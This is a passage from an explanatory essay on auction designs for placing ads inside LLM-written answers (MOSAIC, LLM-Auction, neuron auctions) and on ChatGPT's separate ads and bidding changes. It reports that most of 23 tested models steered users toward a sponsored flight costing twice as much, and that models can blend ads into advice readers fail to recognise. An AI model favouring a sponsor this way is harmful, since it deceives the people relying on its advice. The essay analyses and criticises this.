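Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, τ is 1, and a single advertiser has a reward of 0 for the first and ln 3, or about 1.10, for the second. The weights are 1 and 3, so the chances are 1/4 and 3/4. The table shows what happens if the advertiser reports other rewards for the second reply:

| Reported reward | Chance of second reply | Real expected reward | Payment | Profit |
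|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 |
| ln 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.659 | 0.020 | 0.639 |
| ln 3 (honest) | 0.75 | 0.824 | 0.131 | 0.693 |
| ln 9 | 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.368 | 0.621 |

With no rivals, the payment is τ times the KL divergence that the advertiser causes. A version of VCG that counted only losses to other advertisers would charge this advertiser nothing, so it would report as large a reward as it could.

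If a rival joins whose reward is ln 3 for the first reply and 0 for the second, the chances return to one half each. The first advertiser's presence lowers the rival's expected reward by 0.275, but it also restores the reference model's probabilities, which is worth 0.131 to the extra participant. The first advertiser pays the difference, 0.144.

Like VCG, MOSAIC is vulnerable to false names. If the single advertiser enters twice and reports ln 3 under both names, the probability of the second reply rises to 0.90. Each name pays about 0.072, so the total payment is 0.145 and the advertiser's profit rises from 0.693 to 0.844.

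### Candidates that advertisers help to write

The proof holds for any given set of candidates, but advertisers influence that set through the descriptions they supply to the generating model, such as "MusicMastery: offering online music lessons". Soumalias and colleagues want these descriptions to be factual and easy to check, and compare them to search engine optimization. The descriptions matter with 20 candidates, but they would not with an unlimited number, because the correction in step 3 would cancel their effect.

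An advertiser's payment depends only on how its rewards differ between candidates. If its description leads every candidate to mention it equally favourably, its report changes nothing and it pays nothing. If there is only one candidate, no advertiser pays for anything in that reply. Soumalias and colleagues argue that MOSAIC hardly needs reserve prices because advertisers always compete with the reference model, but this competition disappears if every candidate mentions the advertiser. A platform could restore it by generating some candidates without advertisers' descriptions.

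### Is it safe to take part?

In most auctions, a bidder that stays out gets nothing and pays nothing. In MOSAIC, an advertiser that stays out is still affected by the answer, which may praise a competitor. Soumalias and colleagues show that because rewards can be arbitrarily negative, no truthful payment rule for MOSAIC's lottery can guarantee every advertiser a profit of at least zero. They prove a weaker guarantee, which they call "almost" individual rationality, that an advertiser whose reward is positive for every candidate can expect a positive profit.

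However, joining MOSAIC is safer than this suggests. On a fixed set of candidates, staying out has the same effect as reporting zero for all of them, and an honest report is at least as good as any other, so an honest advertiser does no worse by joining. Suppose the single advertiser's rewards are −ln 3 and 0 instead of 0 and ln 3. The chances and the payment are the same as before, and its expected profit is −0.405, compared with −0.549 if it stayed out.

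This argument has two gaps. If an advertiser actually stays out, the platform stops telling the generating model to mention it, so the candidates change. That probably makes staying out even less attractive, but the proof does not cover this case. The guarantee also holds only on average over the draw. In the original example, the advertiser pays 0.131 in the quarter of cases where it gets the worthless reply. The platform could avoid this by charging 0.174 for the second reply and nothing for the first, the same amount on average.

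### Turning probabilities into money

Few advertisers could write down a reward for every possible reply, so MOSAIC can derive rewards from an advertiser's own language model. The idea comes from a result about models that developers train to maximize a reward minus a KL penalty. Such a model reveals its reward function:

reward = τ_i × ln(probability under the advertiser's model / probability under the reference model) + a constant

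The constant affects neither the chances nor the payments. But τ_i, the strength of the penalty in the advertiser's own training, sets the scale of the reward, and it cannot be inferred from the model, because doubling both the reward and τ_i would have produced the same model. The experiments set τ_i to 1 for everyone. In a real auction, each advertiser would have to state τ_i in money, and this number would work much like a bid.

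The choice also determines how much the reference model influences the best lottery. If there is one advertiser and τ_i equals τ, that lottery is exactly the advertiser's own model.

It is also doubtful that these numbers measure what an advertiser would pay. The logarithm adds up over all the tokens in a reply. If the advertiser's model makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the reward is about 4.0, several times the ln 3 in the example, even if the difference is only stylistic. The proof guarantees that honest reports are best for an advertiser whose values are these numbers. An advertiser that cares about sales would first need a model, or some other scoring function, that reflects sales.

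### The 2024 experiment

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023. They used 50 queries, each with two invented advertisers, and ran each query with 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs. Each advertiser's model was the same Llama model, instructed to advertise that company. All the advertisers reported honestly, so the experiment measured answer quality and payment size but did not test truthfulness.

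Generating candidates with the advertisers' descriptions brought the chosen replies much closer to the ideal lottery, as measured by their average log-probability under that lottery. Four such candidates did better than 20 from the reference model, and 20 such candidates nearly reached the optimum. The researchers could not sample from the ideal lottery, so they estimated the optimum from how probable the reference model's replies are under the reference model itself. A match on this average is encouraging, but two quite different lotteries could have the same average.

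The offset worked as intended, raising the correlation between an advertiser's profit and its reward from 0.4 to 0.8. Advertisers gained on average by taking part when the candidates were based on the descriptions, but lost on average, even with the offset, when the candidates came from the reference model. Twenty candidates were also enough with five or ten advertisers when the researchers raised τ in proportion to their number.

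Generating 20 candidates took 60.5 seconds on one graphics processor, while a single reply took 12 seconds. More processors can reduce the delay but not the total work. For a reply of 200 tokens and two advertisers, MOSAIC requires 4,060 model runs and the token auction requires 400. The number of runs grows faster for the token auction as advertisers join.

### When advertisers know something about the user

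MOSAIC assumes that advertisers know their own values and that the reference model already reflects what is good for the user. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) considers advertisers who also have private information, such as the user's interests. A running-shoe company may know that a user is training for a marathon, and sharing this could improve the answer for everyone.

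Strict truthfulness can't be expected when one advertiser's value depends on what another knows, because a lie by the second can make the first regret its honesty. Bergemann and colleagues find conditions under which a mechanism can maximize total value in an equilibrium where each advertiser does best by being honest as long as the others are honest too. Their framework includes MOSAIC's setting as a special case, but they do not build a practical version.

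### Training the model on bids

*LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids generating multiple candidates by training the model to run the auction itself. The prompt contains the user's query, all the advertisements and their bids, and the model writes one answer. During training, a second model predicts clicks, and the first is trained to write answers with a high total of bid × predicted clicks, minus penalties for badly inserted advertisements and for moving away from the reference model.

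Since this is nearly MOSAIC's target, the truthful payment has the same form as MOSAIC's, but with sums over all possible answers instead of M candidates. Zhao and colleagues consider this payment too computationally demanding, so advertisers pay their own bid for each click.

This gives advertisers a strong reason to bid below their value. In the earlier example, suppose that the second reply always produces one click, worth ln 3, and the first produces none. An advertiser that bids honestly would win the click three quarters of the time but make no profit. Its best bid is zero, which still wins the click half the time for free. The platform then earns nothing, compared with 0.131 under the truthful payment. Zhao and colleagues derive how far below their value advertisers would bid in equilibrium. They also show that an advertiser that wants as much value as possible, subject to a minimum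 return on its spending, should bid its value divided by that return, whatever the others bid. Both results assume a perfectly trained model.

In the simulation, a 4-billion-parameter model answered queries and another language model decided which of 100 real advertisements to click. The method in *LLM-Auction* earned 170.86 per query, compared with 106.56 for MOSAIC and 82.15 for the segment auction, while showing fewer advertisements than either. However, the bids were random numbers, and the revenue figures assume that advertisers pay their full bid for every click. The simulation is a fair test of how well each method matches advertisements to users, but a poor guide to revenue, because advertisers who had to pay their full bids would bid less.

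### Selling neurons

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling influence over a model's internal units, or neurons. For each brand, the platform finds the neurons that most increase the probability of its name without doing the same for competitors. The advertiser pays for some number k of these neurons, and the platform doubles the activity of the top k while the model writes. This requires access to the model's internals, while MOSAIC can work with models through an ordinary programming interface.

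The platform offers each advertiser a menu of values of k with a price for each, including k = 0 for free. An advertiser's prices depend on the other advertisers' bids but not on its own, and it gets the option that is best for it according to its bid. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no boost, the answer briefly mentions the Red Cross. Boosting 200 neurons, at a price of 0.372, produces a longer entry with a link, and boosting 700, at a price of 0.419, moves the entry nearer the top.

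An advertiser cannot change its own menu, so honesty is best if its clicks depend only on its own k. But its bid affects its rivals' prices, and therefore how many neurons they buy. If those purchases reduce its own clicks, it may gain by misreporting. In tests on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a brand's own k had the largest effect on how often the answer mentioned it, but its rivals' k also had some effect. Part of the rivals' effect may come from the method, which scales each layer's activity back to its original total strength after boosting. Boosting one brand therefore weakens everything else. Yun and colleagues need this step because boosting several brands at once can otherwise make the text unstable or repetitive.

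## What truthful bidding does for the reader of the answer

Truthful bidding concerns only what advertisers report to the platform, and the proofs hold whether or not the answer is true. A laptop maker can report its value honestly and win a place in the answer for a sentence that misleads the reader. If the misleading sentence gets more clicks than an accurate one, an auction that ranks advertisers by bid × click-through rate will favour it, and honest bidding will still be every advertiser's best strategy.

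A high honest bid can be a bad sign for the reader. Suppose two airlines fly the same route. One charges 800 and makes 200 profit per ticket, while the other charges 400 and makes 20. If one click in twenty leads to a sale, a click is worth 10 to the expensive airline and 1 to the cheap one, so a truthful auction gives the recommendation to the expensive one. If travellers saw both prices, most would buy the cheaper ticket and the expensive airline's clicks would be worth much less, but a chatbot's recommendation may be the only option they see.

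### Similar text, opposite advice

The platform can protect the reader by giving some weight to the reader's interest through the satisfaction rate, the reserve price or MOSAIC's τ. It chooses that weight itself, and the experiments mostly measure the reader's interest by how close the answer is to the one without advertisements.

Suppose someone who prints a few pages a month asks which of two printers to buy. Without advertising, the model answers, "Both print well, but buy the Corvo, because the Lumen's ink dries out between uses." If Lumen's maker wins the auction, the model might swap the two names. The new answer is false and gives the opposite advice, but the two answers would be identical under a measure that only counts words. The segment-auction experiments compared embeddings, which also reflect word order, but swapping two names in a long answer would probably change its embedding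 very little. A reserve price based on relevance does not help, because both printers fit the question equally well.

KL divergence measures how unusual the new answers are for the reference model, which is only loosely related to how much they harm the reader. It works better as a measure of harm when the model is confident. If the model recommends the Corvo in 90% of its answers and the Lumen in 10%, making every answer recommend the Lumen gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. If the model is undecided between the two, the same change gives only ln 2, or 0.69, however much the reader loses by it. Making every answer open with a harmless greeting that the model would otherwise use one time in a hundred gives ln 100, or 4.61.

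Even a correction can count as distortion, for example when the unsponsored answer recommends a printer that is no longer on sale and an advertiser's version fixes the error.

### Who pays for the distortion

The penalty for distortion still does some good. Suppose Lumen's maker is the only advertiser in MOSAIC and values a recommendation at ln 9, or about 2.20, and buying the wrong printer costs the reader 5. Without advertising, 10% of answers recommend the Lumen. The table shows what happens at three values of τ when the advertiser reports honestly:

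| τ | Answers recommending the Lumen | Advertiser's payment | Advertiser's added value | Reader's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.88 | 1.76 | 4.00 |

The advertiser pays for the distortion, and a high τ keeps most answers right. But the payment goes to the platform, and in every row it is much smaller than the reader's loss. Over this range, the platform also earns more by lowering τ. It may still keep τ high because bad advice drives readers away, but it has this incentive only if readers find out that the advice was bad.

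If the platform also entered the reader's loss of 5 as a bid against the Lumen answer, only 0.7% of answers would recommend the Lumen at τ = 1. The platform would have to estimate this loss for every question and product, and truthful bidding by advertisers would not ensure that it does so honestly.

### How the experiments insert the advertisement

The text also depends on what the platform tells the model to do with the winning advertiser. Feizi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "promote" the laptop. The instruction in the segment-auction experiment was to "connect the answer and the advertisement very naturally", and in MOSAIC it was to "try to mention" the advertisers.

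A model told to "promote" a product has to praise it whether or not it suits the reader. A model told to "try to mention" the product doesn't have to praise it, and has some room to leave it out if it doesn't fit. "Very naturally" describes how the advertisement should blend into the answer, and the better a model follows this instruction, the harder the advertisement is to spot. These differences make it difficult to compare answer quality across papers, because some of the variation comes from the prompts rather than the auctions.

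### What readers notice and prefer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Ads that Talk Back* that instructing models to serve advertisements lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. But a test of general ability would not detect the swapped printers. The 179 participants in their study often failed to recognize advertisements embedded in the answers.

Some users worry about this. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025 for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*. More than a third of the written comments about concerns mentioned trust and objectivity, and one participant feared that hidden advertisements would lead to "unconscious biased choices". About a fifth of the comments raised the risk that the model would invent facts about the product. The sample is too small to show how common these worries are.

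In a larger experiment, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested where an advertisement should go and whether a "Sponsored" label changes this. The researchers inserted the same advertisement into 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared the versions in pairs on six criteria, with and without the label, making 18,576 judgments in total. The researchers converted these choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means no particular preference.

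Without a label, annotators liked the advertisement best late in the answer (0.352, compared with 0.281 after it). With a label, they preferred it after the answer (0.364, compared with 0.252 late in it). They disliked advertisements at the front in both cases. A platform that learned its satisfaction rate from preferences like these would therefore tend to blend unlabelled advertisements into the text, where readers have the most trouble telling them apart from advice.

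When advertisements were labelled, the position after the answer also scored highest for clicks, at 0.369, so the position readers preferred also suited the advertiser. However, annotators only chose which advertisement they would click if they had to click one. The scores also compare positions within each condition, so they don't measure how many clicks an advertiser loses by adding a label. The answer itself stayed the same, so the experiment did not test what happens when the advice changes to suit a sponsor.

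The framework of Feizi and colleagues requires predicting satisfaction automatically, and the same data show how hard that is. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models on predicting whether annotators would choose one version, the other or a tie. The best was right about half the time, and even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions switched places. A much smaller model trained on the human judgments did somewhat better, at 51% with labels and 56% without.

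### Models that favour a sponsor

Some experiments on the models themselves test whether advertising changes their advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, reports that most of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight.

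The later paper also tested four requests that users could add to protect themselves. The most effective, a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in the OpenAI models. So the models could compare the flights fairly when asked. But this helps only readers who think to ask, and a platform could instruct its model to resist such requests.

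Neither experiment included an auction, and a truthful one would have made no difference, because the model favours the sponsor after the platform has chosen it.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT keeps its advertisements out of the answer. In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisements will always be separate and clearly labelled. On February 9, it began testing them below answers in the United States, for adults using the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. The test excludes conversations near sensitive topics such as health and politics, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day.

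OpenAI argues that advertising pays for wider access. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, while ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. This is less than a dollar a year per user, but advertising was still new or absent in many countries. For someone who can't afford a subscription, seeing a labelled advertisement below a good answer may well be a fair exchange for access.

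EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company selects an advertisement:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and looks for matching advertisements.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. The system checks the candidates for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and applies rules on targeting, content and budgets.
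4. An auction tool decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check removes advertisements that are inappropriate or arrive too late.

A separate model then introduces the advertisement in neutral wording. The advertising system runs on different models and code from those that write the answer, so a fault in it does not delay the reply. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, says a language model runs the auctions, which is consistent with this account if the model calls the auction tool and the tool sets the price.

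OpenAI has published only an outline of its pricing rule. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of the start of November 2026, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximize "both advertiser and user value". If the system shows one advertisement, ranks candidates by bid × relevance and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won, the winner pays the truthful price from the laptop example. But the page does not give the formula for relevance, the weight on user value or any reserve price, or explain what happens when several advertisements appear. If the system uses a generalized second-price (GSP) auction in that case, an advertiser could gain by misreporting its value.

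Advertisers can't easily work out the missing details from their bills. The help page recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, while *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports prices from $3 to $22 and no official benchmarks to explain the range.

### When software chooses the bid

Until recently, an advertiser in ChatGPT could state the most it would pay for a click, which is the kind of report the theory assumes. OpenAI is now phasing this out, and in August 2026 it made automated bidding the default for eligible new ad groups. The software tries to get as many clicks or sales as possible from a budget, with no guarantee about what each one costs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups*).

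On November 9, OpenAI introduced targets for the average cost of a click or sale, which replace maximum bids in new campaigns. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* that the software may bid above or below the target in any single auction, and that maximum bids will end entirely on January 1, 2027.

An advertiser that wants to maximize profit has a true value to report but no true target average price, because the best target depends on what rivals bid. Suppose a click is worth 5 to the advertiser, and three clicks are available at second prices of 2, 4 and 6. With a maximum bid of 5, the advertiser buys the first two clicks and makes a profit of 4. With a target average of 5, the software can buy all three for 12, an average of 4 each, and the profit falls to 3. A target of 3 would restore the profit of 4. But if the prices were 4, 4.50 and 6, a target of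 3 would buy nothing, and the advertiser would need a target of at least 4.25 to get the two clicks worth buying.

The result is different for an advertiser that actually wants as many clicks as possible at an average cost of at most 5, much like the advertisers with return targets in *LLM-Auction*. Its honest report is 5, and no other target serves it better if prices are fixed and the software works perfectly. "Truthful" here means reporting a goal honestly. Even this weaker property can fail when rivals' software reacts to the advertiser's purchases, because prices are no longer fixed.

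Individual rationality also changes, because a maximum bid of 5 guarantees that no click costs more than 5, while a target of 5 lets the software buy the click that costs 6.

Targets also give OpenAI more control over prices, because it now chooses the losing bids as well as running the auction. Suppose advertisements A and B are equally relevant, B has a target average cost of 3, and OpenAI's software bids 6 for A. If the software bids 3 for B, A wins and pays 3. If it bids 5 for B, A still wins but pays 5. B pays nothing in either case, so its average cost stays within the target. There is no public evidence that OpenAI raises losing bids to increase its revenue, but an advertiser could not tell from its own costs whether this was happening.

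### What separate placement solves

If OpenAI keeps its promise, an advertiser cannot buy the swapped printer names, and the platform does not need a τ to limit changes to the answer. The click-through rate of a fixed advertisement is also easier to predict, as in search, but this advantage is smaller when the platform changes the advertisement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now rewrite advertisers' headlines and translate their text. An advertiser that cares about wording may then bid on text it has not seen.

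Readers have no good way to check the promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that, without access to the training data and methods, users cannot tell whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product. Outsiders could compare answers from accounts with and without advertising, but this would miss any bias common to both. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but did not name the metrics or give figures. Stable trust would also be weak evidence that the promise is being kept, since readers can't lose trust over a bias they don't notice.

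A separate advertisement can still give bad advice. The Lumen's maker could advertise below an answer that recommends the Corvo, and the matching system would probably rate the ad as highly relevant. But the reader would at least see the unsponsored advice and a label on the advertisement.

Other companies sell space around AI-written answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Google began showing advertisements with its AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and had added eleven countries by that December. Ai and colleagues cite OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search engine, as companies that leave the answer unchanged and add the advertisement separately.

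OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) introduced in September. A user who clicks an advertisement can chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Because the user has chosen to talk to a sponsor, the sponsorship is clearer than in a sentence hidden in an answer. But the auction only sets the price of bringing the user to the agent, whose advice can be as one-sided as the sponsor likes within OpenAI's rules.
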